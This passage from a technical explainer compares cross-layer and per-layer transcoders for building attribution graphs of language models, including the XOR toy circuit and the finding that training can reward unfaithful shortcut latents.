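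With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, and per-layer transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues took the prompts from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept only those where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy cases and all cases where the model was wrong, so the 50% figure doesn't show how often the two models would agree on ordinary text. Barez and colleagues repeat the figure as a share of prompts from the Pile, which leaves out the filtering.

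A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each token attends to each earlier one) and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides.
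2. They replace the MLPs with the CLT and hold the recorded quantities fixed.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error term, $y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$, which makes up the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction.

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on the prompt it was built for. The error terms would guarantee this match even for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with random weights, so the match isn't evidence that the CLT is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

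### Attribution graphs

Holding the attention patterns and normalisation fixed makes everything between two latents linear. The influence of one latent on another is then a single number. Let $v_s^k$ be the vector that latent s writes at layer k, and $u_t$ the encoder vector of a later latent t. The edge from s to t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (v_s^k)^\top J_k\, u_t$$

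Here $J_k$ is the linear map that carries a vector from layer k to where t reads, both directly along the residual stream and through the fixed attention blocks. The sum runs over every layer that s writes to before t reads.

For example, a "Copenhagen" latent at layer 3 might have an activation of 10 and write to layers 3, 4 and 5. If its decoder vectors for those layers have dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the encoder vector of a "Denmark" latent at layer 6, the edge between the two latents has a weight of 10 × 0.4 = 4. If a latent for "a country comes next" contributes 3 and an error term contributes 1, the "Denmark" latent receives 8. This is above its threshold of 5, so it is active, but it would be inactive without the 4 from "Copenhagen". The weights into a latent always add up exactly to its value before the threshold is applied. But each edge is a total over layers, so the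 graph doesn't show that layer 3 contributed half of the 4.

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. For example, when Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive latents, even if their inactivity matters. When a question concerns a well-known person, for example, other latents suppress Haiku's "can't answer" latents, so a standard graph omits them.

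Graphs for short prompts can have millions of edges, so the method prunes them. It takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² gives the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The pruning first keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand. In one graph, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the prompt was an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered.

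PLTs can also supply the latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used PLTs to study how Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, latents for "accountant" activated latents that promote "an", the article that "accountant" needs. Changing the strength of planning latents like these had a much weaker effect on the article when the researchers held all other latents fixed. Part of the influence therefore passes through intermediate latents.

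### What the cross-layer design gained

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs on the 18-layer model. Each had 10 million latents in total, although the CLT had more parameters and took more compute to train. They used three measures of a graph:

- The average path length is the number of steps from the prompt to the output, weighted by influence.
- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.
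- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt without ending at an error node.

| Measure | CLT | PLTs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One graph, for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One graph, for "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone) |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same telephone graph |
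| Same top token as the original | About 50% | Lower | Share of the filtered prompts |

Ameisen and colleagues chose the examples in the first three rows to illustrate the size of the difference. Over a larger set of prompts, moving from PLTs to a CLT also raised the average scores, and by more than any other change of method they tried.

The path lengths may explain most of the gap in replacement scores. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, a path of $n$ steps keeps a share of about $0.8^n$. Combining the completeness scores and path lengths in the table gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that two dictionaries can explain each step about equally well but get very different replacement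 scores because one has fewer steps to explain. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model itself takes fewer steps.

Other groups have found a smaller advantage. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, trained CLTs and PLTs with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for a given number of active latents, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse. The ranking was the same on Llama 3.2 1B. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that the two types performed very similarly as replacements for the MLPs in an image model.

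It's also unclear why writing to several layers helps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues leave open what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model. One hypothesis is that part of each MLP passes features on linearly, and that the connections capture this. If so, PLTs with an added linear connection should do about as well as CLTs, but on GPT-2 they didn't.

### The Copenhagen chain

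On the capital-analogy prompt, the shorter paths leave out the seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" latents described earlier and the reinforcement between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents, both of which appear in the PLT graph. A "Copenhagen" latent strengthens a "Denmark" latent at a later layer, which strengthens another "Copenhagen" latent at a later layer still. This isn't a literal loop, since information only moves up through the layers.

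The CLT graph replaces the whole "Copenhagen" chain with latents at layer 1, which write directly to the later layers. The researcher no longer has to recognise seven nodes as one feature. The trace is also less likely to break. If each of seven PLTs had a 90% chance of containing its latent in the chain, all seven latents would be present only 48% of the time. The trace ends at an error node wherever a latent is missing.

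However, the mutual reinforcement disappears from the graph as well. If the PLT graph is right, suppressing "Denmark" in the middle layers should weaken "Copenhagen" in later ones. Nothing in the CLT graph implies this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the reinforcement occurs in the original model. The PLT graph alone can't establish whether it does, because PLTs are also trained approximations. Critics argue more generally that CLTs skip steps the model takes.

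Strengthening "Copenhagen" repeatedly may be useful because the residual stream grows across layers. Each block reads the stream after layer normalisation, which divides it by roughly its overall size. Heimersheim and Turner found that this size grows exponentially from layer to layer in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same in their 18-layer model. A "Copenhagen" vector of length 3 makes up a tenth of a stream of size 30. If the stream grows to 120 and the vector stays the same, it makes up only a fortieth, and later layers read it at a quarter of its former strength. To keep it at a tenth, the layers have to add 9 to its length.

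Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that the residual stream's growth across layers makes room for new information. A layer can write new features at a larger scale and let an old one fade by comparison, instead of erasing it by writing its negative. Layers must then amplify any feature the model still needs, because a feature whose vector merely persists loses influence. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent all of this amplification with one latent, while per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need a new latent at every layer that contributes. The CLT therefore gives a better count of features, although PLTs better show which layers amplify them.

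### Steering without counting an effect twice

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. They usually change a latent's strength and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts, but the obvious way to do this is wrong with a CLT.

Suppose the MLP at layer 1 writes "Copenhagen" with length 1, and the MLPs at layers 2 and 3 each add half of what they find. The stream contains "Copenhagen" at lengths of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 after the three layers. A CLT can describe this with one latent whose decoder vectors have lengths 1, 0.5 and 0.75. A researcher now adds these vectors, layer by layer, while the model processes a prompt that doesn't mention Copenhagen:

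| After layer | Added by the model's MLP | Added by the researcher | Total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

The later MLPs respond to the vector from layer 1 as they normally do, and the researcher then adds their contribution a second time. The excess grows with every layer. The total would be correct if the feature arose through cross-layer superposition, because each of the three MLPs would compute its part from other features and wouldn't respond to the added vector.

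Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to avoid this problem. They run the model normally and record the output of each MLP. They then choose a range of layers, add the latent's decoder vectors to the recorded outputs in that range, and fix the MLP outputs at the resulting values. In the example, the MLPs at layers 2 and 3 can no longer respond to the change, so the total after layer 3 is 2.25. MLPs after the chosen range run freely.

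The disadvantage of constrained patching is that the researcher has to choose where the range ends. Within the range, the change can't set off further effects through the MLPs. If the range covered the whole model, every MLP output would be fixed in advance and the experiment would test nothing. Iterative patching includes these further effects by recalculating the latents within the range, but reconstruction errors can build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Two studies that steer the same latent may therefore have run different experiments, depending on which method they used.

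### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the later latents changed. The graphs' estimates of how much one latent influences another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs ranked the effects by size fairly well.

The test is easier to pass than it may seem. The influence scores have no sign, so the researchers compared only the sizes of effects, not whether one latent strengthened or weakened another. Direct edges are also almost certain to pass because, with attention patterns fixed, patching a latent changes the input to a later latent through the same linear path used to calculate the edge. The test is more informative about indirect effects, which have to continue as predicted from the second latent to a third and on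 to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models more broadly. They made the same small change to the original model and the local replacement model, then measured how closely the resulting changes agreed at later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever their lengths, so almost all of the error one layer later comes from direction.

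The errors compound in later layers. The direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also makes layer normalisation divide by a larger number, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. Larger CLTs did not help, and the largest were slightly less faithful than smaller ones.

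PLTs performed about as well as CLTs in this experiment. Cosine similarities were broadly similar, and PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the change. Errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLT models, perhaps because information has to pass through more latents. So although CLTs did clearly better on path length and replacement score, they weren't clearly more faithful in this experiment.

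Targeted experiments usually had the effects predicted from the graphs. But the researchers often changed whole groups of latents at once and chose the layer range with the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often wasn't enough to change an output, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. Such results support a graph's links showing that one group of latents promotes another, but not its exact edge weights.

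### What fixed attention leaves out

The graphs include the information that attention blocks move between tokens, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but omits the important step, how the model found the right word to copy. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter B from the list of options, but not how it determined that option B, 1945, was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

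Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem in July 2025. An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own attention pattern. Before the final normalisation of the pattern, a head's score for attending from token q to token k is a product of the two residual streams, $h_q^\top W_{QK} h_k$. If each stream is a sum of latents, with activations $z_i$ and directions $v_i$, the score (leaving out errors and constants) becomes

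$$\sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)} z_j^{(k)}\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Each term shows how much one pair of latents contributes to the score. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended to tokens with an active "correct answer" latent. When the researchers weakened this latent on option B and strengthened it on another option, the model's answer changed.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry a given edge, which cross-layer latents don't show. An edge between latents ten layers apart sums every route through the heads in between. With 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion. The researchers therefore went back to a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one attention block. To explain attention, they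 gave up the CLT's main advantage, a single latent for a feature that spans many layers, as well as the exact linear edges through the MLPs.

The new graphs showed computations that the old ones could not. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they didn't. Haiku didn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow". When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the latents that the heads read, the answer changed from yes to no. The comparison takes place in the attention scores, which a CLT graph treats as given. The method still doesn't fully explain attention patterns, because they depend on competition between tokens, and researchers have to look through the scores by hand to find out why a head didn't attend to a token. In the multiple-choice example, error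 nodes also hid part of how the "correct answer" latents arose.

Attention may be spread over layers just as MLP computations are. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a single SAE on the information carried by the heads of both layer 4 and layer 10 of an 18-layer model. This SAE used about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error. They chose these layers because both contain heads that clearly copy earlier text, so other pairs of layers may have less in common.

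Later work has tried to make attention easier to interpret. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces attention blocks as well as MLPs with sparse dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with separate attention nodes, each listed with the latent pairs that explain it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that each token attends to few others. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs accounted for 90% of the attribution in CLT graphs of GPT-2. These graphs describe the retrained model, so they explain the original only if the extra training left its mechanisms intact.

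## The case for keeping layers separate

On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT merged a chain of latents that all stood for the same city, so no feature was lost. But a CLT could also leave out a feature altogether, whereas per-layer dictionaries count some features many times. For example, if the early "Copenhagen" latents wrote "say Denmark" directly to a late layer, the graph would go from the city to the answer without the country in between, even if the model had worked out the country first.

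Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual way of training CLTs rewards such omissions. They built a small network whose steps they knew, trained both kinds of transcoder on it, then looked for signs of the same error in language models.

### A circuit with two known steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has a residual stream and two MLPs but no attention, and Lange and colleagues set its weights by hand. Numbering the layers from 0, as they do, layer 0 has four neurons:

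$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Neuron e is 1 when a is true and b is false, and f is 1 when b is true and a is false, so e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The final neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of all four, so its output is positive only if both XORs are true.

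Take a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. Then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0. In the same way, g = 0 and h = 1. The final neuron gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. If d changes to −1, h falls to 0 and i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 0.

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with one another. Layer 1 reads only e, f, g and h. Without them, i is 0 for every input, so this is a multi-step circuit rather than two layers sharing one computation.

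### What the two transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder (PLT) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer in the CLT. Each reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly.

The PLT kept the two steps apart. Its layer-0 latents predicted e to h from the inputs. At layer 1, its encoder put weight only on e to h, and its latents were active only when the whole expression was true.

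The CLT never activated a latent at layer 1. It used eight latents at layer 0 as a lookup table, with about two active on a typical input. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each activated on a case in which one XOR is false, and cancelled the values that should be zero. On the input above, a single latent wrote e and h at layer 0 and i at layer 1.

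An attribution graph from this CLT would have arrows to i from the inputs but none from e or h. Someone reading it would conclude the two layers work in parallel. They would also expect i to stay at 1 if e and h were missing from layer 1's input, but in the network it falls to 0.

The lookup table is possible because one layer can compute the whole expression. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 on the input above and 0 on the other fifteen. Three more neurons with different signs do the same for the other true cases, and the four together compute i in one step.

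A skipped step can matter even when a description correctly predicts a network's output over a whole range of inputs it was never fitted to, because the description can still be wrong about what happens when someone edits the network. Testing these four neurons on values other than +1 and −1 may not reveal the skipped step, since they give the same i as the original network for all inputs between −1 and 1. The two differ only outside that range. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original network gives i = 1 and the four neurons give i = 0.

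A harder objection is that sixteen inputs are easy to memorise, whereas a lookup table for ordinary text might need far more latents than any CLT has. A CLT trained on such text might have to learn the real steps instead. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

On the input above, a faithful description needs three active latents, one each for e, h and i. If each has a decoder vector of length 1, the joined penalty charges for a total length of 3. The lookup latent writes all three values by itself, and its joined decoder vector has a length of √3, or about 1.7. It also reduces the number of active latents from three to one. (Lange and colleagues standardised the activations before training, so the lengths in their CLT were different.)

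This lowers the penalty because a CLT needs active latents at layer 0 anyway, to predict that layer's output. Once a latent is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another latent at a later layer adds a full new term. TopK dictionaries don't penalise length, so the additional decoder vectors add no penalty. The loss doesn't depend on whether the original model computed its outputs the same way.

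A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is penalized for the latents that a given text activates, not for the size of its dictionary. With thousands of latents per layer, it can keep a separate one for each special case. The penalty therefore may not discourage shortcuts, even though a shallow description usually needs more latents in total than a deep one.

Lange and colleagues think the most promising approach is to penalise the sum of a latent's decoder lengths at each layer. In the example, the lookup latent's penalty would then be √2 + 1, or about 2.4. This is closer to 3 but still lower, because the latent also merges e and h within layer 0. So the summed penalty weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. This fits with Hansen's trial on the Qwen 3 models, where using summed lengths made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers. But the trial didn't test whether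 any skipped steps had reappeared.

Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would stop early latents from bypassing most of the model, but a latent could still skip a step within its window, and in the XOR network a two-layer window is enough for that to happen. Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding latents whose activations follow those of real neurons at each layer, which addresses faithfulness more directly. They had not systematically tested these remedies when they proposed them.

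### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have unusually many active latents. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs with 10,000 latents per layer on 100 million tokens of web text, aiming for 12 to 15 active latents per layer. They trained the PLTs together, with one loss summed over all layers, so that the PLTs could also have more active latents in some layers than in others.

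In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer design, not from GPT-2's activations.

However, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that works as intended should also have many active latents in early layers, because it represents an amplification chain once, where the chain begins. Lange and colleagues point out that a feature that persists to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut that skips layers 1 to 9. The high number of active latents in early layers shows that the CLT moves work there, but not how much of that work consists of skipped steps. The pattern also varies between models. In the Qwen3-8B CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the number of active latents peaks in the middle layers, although the first few layers still get more than the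 difficulty of their outputs would suggest.

A second experiment used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet. Lange and colleagues give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. For each graph, they calculated what share of the positive contributions to the most likely next token came from latents up to a given layer. With PLTs, this share grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last, whereas with a CLT nearly all the positive contributions came from latents in layers 0 and 1.

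This contrast is larger than the one in GPT-2, but the comparison is less controlled. The CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, so they may also differ in training data, size or sparsity. When a model does recite a text from memory, a short path from the early layers may be correct.

### The software licence

The MIT licence, a short text attached to much free software, allows users to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Given the words before it, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The model could be reciting the licence, or it could be using general knowledge of English, which calls for another verb of the same form. Lange and colleagues found that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders point to different explanations.

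In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce "sell". One group promotes all forms of the word, including "sold" and "selling". Its input comes from latents for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, plus some direct connections from the words of the licence. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Its input comes from the verbs in the list and from latents for legal and software text. On this account, the model applies its ordinary grammar and uses memory to correct the result.

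The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to latents at layers 0 and 1, which identify single tokens or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list latents in this graph. If this graph is right, the model looks up the next word of a memorised text without using grammar.

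They then tested whether the verb-list latents reflect something in the model. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering the latents in the opposite direction (a factor of −0.7) changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence shifted predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

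The invented licence is the strongest evidence here. Gemma can't have memorised it, so the latents must influence verb forms more generally. If they had been active only on the MIT licence, a CLT could reasonably have merged them into a latent for that licence. Since they also work on the invented one, merging them removes a feature the model has.

But the experiment does not show how much the model depends on grammar when it recites the real licence. Changing "sell" to "selling" shows that the verb-list directions can affect the answer, but a strong intervention can do that even if the model would have reached the answer without them. Lange and colleagues accept that, with no known circuit to compare against, the intermediate step may be an artefact of the PLTs, and the CLT may correctly show memorisation.

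This CLT may lack the latents for a more ordinary reason, such as its limited size. We can't distinguish a gap in one dictionary from a bias in the method using one prompt. Memorised text may also be an unrepresentative test, because Lange and colleagues say that CLTs fail on memorised sequences for reasons they haven't been able to explain.

### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

Training each transcoder on one layer doesn't guarantee that it finds the right mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network of a single layer, in a note that describes itself as preliminary. The network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

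$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When trained on varied inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these two latents for each input position. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, in the training data. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that recognises it and writes the whole answer. It also adjusted the latents for the three positions so that they stayed inactive on this input. The transcoder memorised the repeated input, even though the network does not treat it differently from other inputs.

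Memorising the repeated input brings the same kind of saving as in the XOR network. The correct description of the input uses three latents of length 1, while the memorised one uses a single latent of length √3. Olah found that memorisation depended on the input's frequency multiplied by the strength of the training penalty on active latents.

The licence result has another possible explanation. Web text contains many copies of the MIT licence, so training rewards a sparse dictionary of either kind for memorising it, whether or not the model did. The comma latent in the CLT graph might result from this repetition rather than from skipped layers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a CLT and a set of PLTs on the same text, with the same number of copies of the licence.

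A chain of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) has to match the model after each MLP, using one layer of latents at a time, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's. Olah illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Two algorithms can sort a list correctly by different methods, but if they must also have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

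A CLT also has to match every MLP's output, but it can compute each one without using the earlier ones. In the XOR network, it reproduced the correct values after both layers, and it computed the second set from the original inputs instead of from the first set. Having to match the output at each layer is a weaker constraint when earlier latents can write later outputs in advance.

The safeguard is incomplete even for PLTs, because the inputs a to d are still in the residual stream when layer 1 reads it. A PLT at layer 1 could have used the four lookup neurons, with no more latents active on any input than in the correct solution. The PLT that Lange and colleagues trained read e to h instead, but its architecture didn't require this.

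Olah tried to correct the problem by adding a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. A Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the memorised latent, although some other latents remained slightly distorted. Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to random small changes gives the same penalty on average and takes much less. Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable in real models. If a model stores features in superposition, the neurons that carry one feature also carry parts of others, and those parts appear in the Jacobian as noise.

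The same penalty would detect the CLT's shortcut. When the XOR expression is true, the output of layer 1 changes with e and h, but the CLT's prediction of it doesn't, because the CLT has no active latents at layer 1. However, it would also penalize merging that researchers want. If layers 12 to 19 each strengthen "Denmark", the output of layer 19 depends on the "Denmark" it receives. A CLT that represents the whole chain with one latent at layer 12 lacks this dependence at layer 19. Matching every layer's Jacobian would therefore make a CLT more like a set of PLTs.

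### Evidence from other groups

Researchers can check a CLT trained on GPT-2 small against a circuit they had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a CLT it trained on the same model. This work replicates the CLT method, not the criticism by Lange and colleagues.

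The CLT had about 590,000 latents, with 79 active per token. Many of the influential ones were clearly relevant to the task, but they were less tidy than the known neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the year in the prompt. Another contributed only for years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help find a later year. Goodfire says the narrowest latents look like lookups for special cases.

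That resembles the XOR result, but there are at least two other explanations. Goodfire chose the latents from a graph of one prompt, which contained 1711, and this favours latents that specialise in numbers near 11. Sparse dictionaries in general may also tend to learn special cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues make this point about addition. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but transcoder graphs show latents for particular combinations of inputs. Goodfire didn't train PLTs for comparison, so we can't tell from its results whether the cross-layer design made the problem worse.

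Goodfire found that the latents with the strongest direct effect on the predicted year were often in later layers, and the top one for the answer "18" was in layer 8 of 12. This counts against Lange and colleagues, because not all of this CLT's important computation was in layers 0 and 1. However, the two measurements aren't equivalent, since Goodfire ranked only direct connections from latents at the last token, where late latents have an advantage.

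Image models provide a closer comparison of the two designs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* replaced the MLPs of a 12-layer model, CLIP ViT-B/32, with CLTs and with PLTs of the same sparsity. The paper then measured how often the model still classified images correctly. These are the results on 100 categories from the ImageNet collection, where the original model is right 80.4% of the time:

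| MLPs replaced, for all tokens | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Last five | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Last nine | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| All twelve | 70.1% | 68.9% |

The PLTs did slightly better when most of the model was replaced, but the differences are small. Accuracy is also a poor test of faithfulness, because both transcoders for the XOR network produced perfect outputs but only one followed the same steps as the network.

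In the paper's analysis of layers, latents at each layer accounted for most of that layer's own MLP output for tokens that represent patches of the image, but many earlier layers contributed for the token that summarises the whole image. A CLT can write to all later layers even when its latents mainly reconstruct the output of their own layer, so the collapse into early layers isn't inevitable. Whether it happens seems to depend on the model and the kind of token.

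The perturbation experiments on Anthropic's 18-layer model, described earlier, compared CLTs and PLTs more directly. The two predicted the effects of small changes about equally well. If CLTs regularly skipped steps that PLTs captured, they would probably have done clearly worse. But this result is an average over many changes, so it could hide serious errors in a few circuits.

A CLT with shortcuts makes a sequence of steps look like one, whereas a crosscoder can make features look more widely shared across layers than they are. A crosscoder latent with long decoder vectors at many layers often depends on only one or two of those layers. According to *fmxcoders*, such latents tend to respond to surface patterns such as digits, while latents that depend on several layers more often correspond to concepts such as US states and cities.

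### Cutting the link between two layers

Comparing dictionaries can show that they disagree, but not which is right. Lange and colleagues propose a test on the original model. A researcher removes one layer's output from the input of a later layer, but leaves it in the residual stream for all the others. If the later layer depends on that output, its own contribution should change.

In the XOR network, this means hiding e to h from layer 1. The final value then drops to 0 on every input, which refutes the CLT's account. Unlike deleting layer 0's output, this test leaves e to h in the stream and removes only their link to layer 1.

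Suppose a researcher does the same in a language model, hiding what layer 12 wrote from layer 13. If no other layer compensates, the result depends on which of the five histories is true:

| History | What layer 13 does after the cut | Effect on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Adds nothing, as before | None |
| Cross-layer superposition | Writes its own part, as before | None |
| Amplification chain | No longer strengthens the feature | Weaker, or lost |
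| Drift | No longer writes the new direction | Lost if later layers read that direction |
| Multi-step circuit | No longer produces the second feature | Lost |

Lange and colleagues' test distinguishes cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit, as they intended. But a failure after the cut doesn't prove that there were two distinct features, because the same failure would occur in an amplification chain. If the aim is to count features, a CLT correctly represents such a chain with a single latent.

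A feature's direction can drift between layers, so layers 12 and 13 may write the same feature along nearly perpendicular directions. The crosscoder experiments suggest that many features drift. People who favor keeping layers separate also cite nearly perpendicular directions as clear evidence of two features, but a better check is whether the directions are active on different texts. A guidebook may mention Copenhagen without discussing Denmark, and a history of Denmark may never mention Copenhagen. If one direction is active only on the guidebook and the other only on the history, they represent different features.

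If a behaviour persists after a researcher cuts the connection between two steps, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may use both those steps and a shortcut. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which Gemma 2 2B should complete with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas" latents, which activate "say Austin" latents, but direct paths also run from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the researcher cut the connection between "Texas" and "say Austin", the direct paths might be enough to produce the right answer. The researcher would have to measure how much the probability of "Austin" fell, not just whether it remained the top prediction.

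In a real model, it is hard to hide part of a layer's input without affecting anything else. The XOR network gives every value its own direction, so hiding e to h affects nothing else. When features are in superposition, removing the "Texas" direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Removing everything layer 12 wrote does more damage, and layer 13 might fail just because its input no longer looks like anything it received in training. A useful control is to remove an equally large but unrelated part of the input and check whether the behaviour persists.

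The researcher also needs to know which direction to remove. If the direction comes from a PLT, a large effect would confirm that the later layer uses it, but a small effect could mean that the PLT found the wrong direction. A 40-layer model also has 780 pairs of layers whose link could be cut, before counting links through attention to other tokens. Building a CLT graph and a PLT graph for the same prompt can narrow the search to places where they differ, such as the verb-list latents in the licence example, but this would miss any step that both graphs leave out.

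## The case for decomposing weights instead of activations

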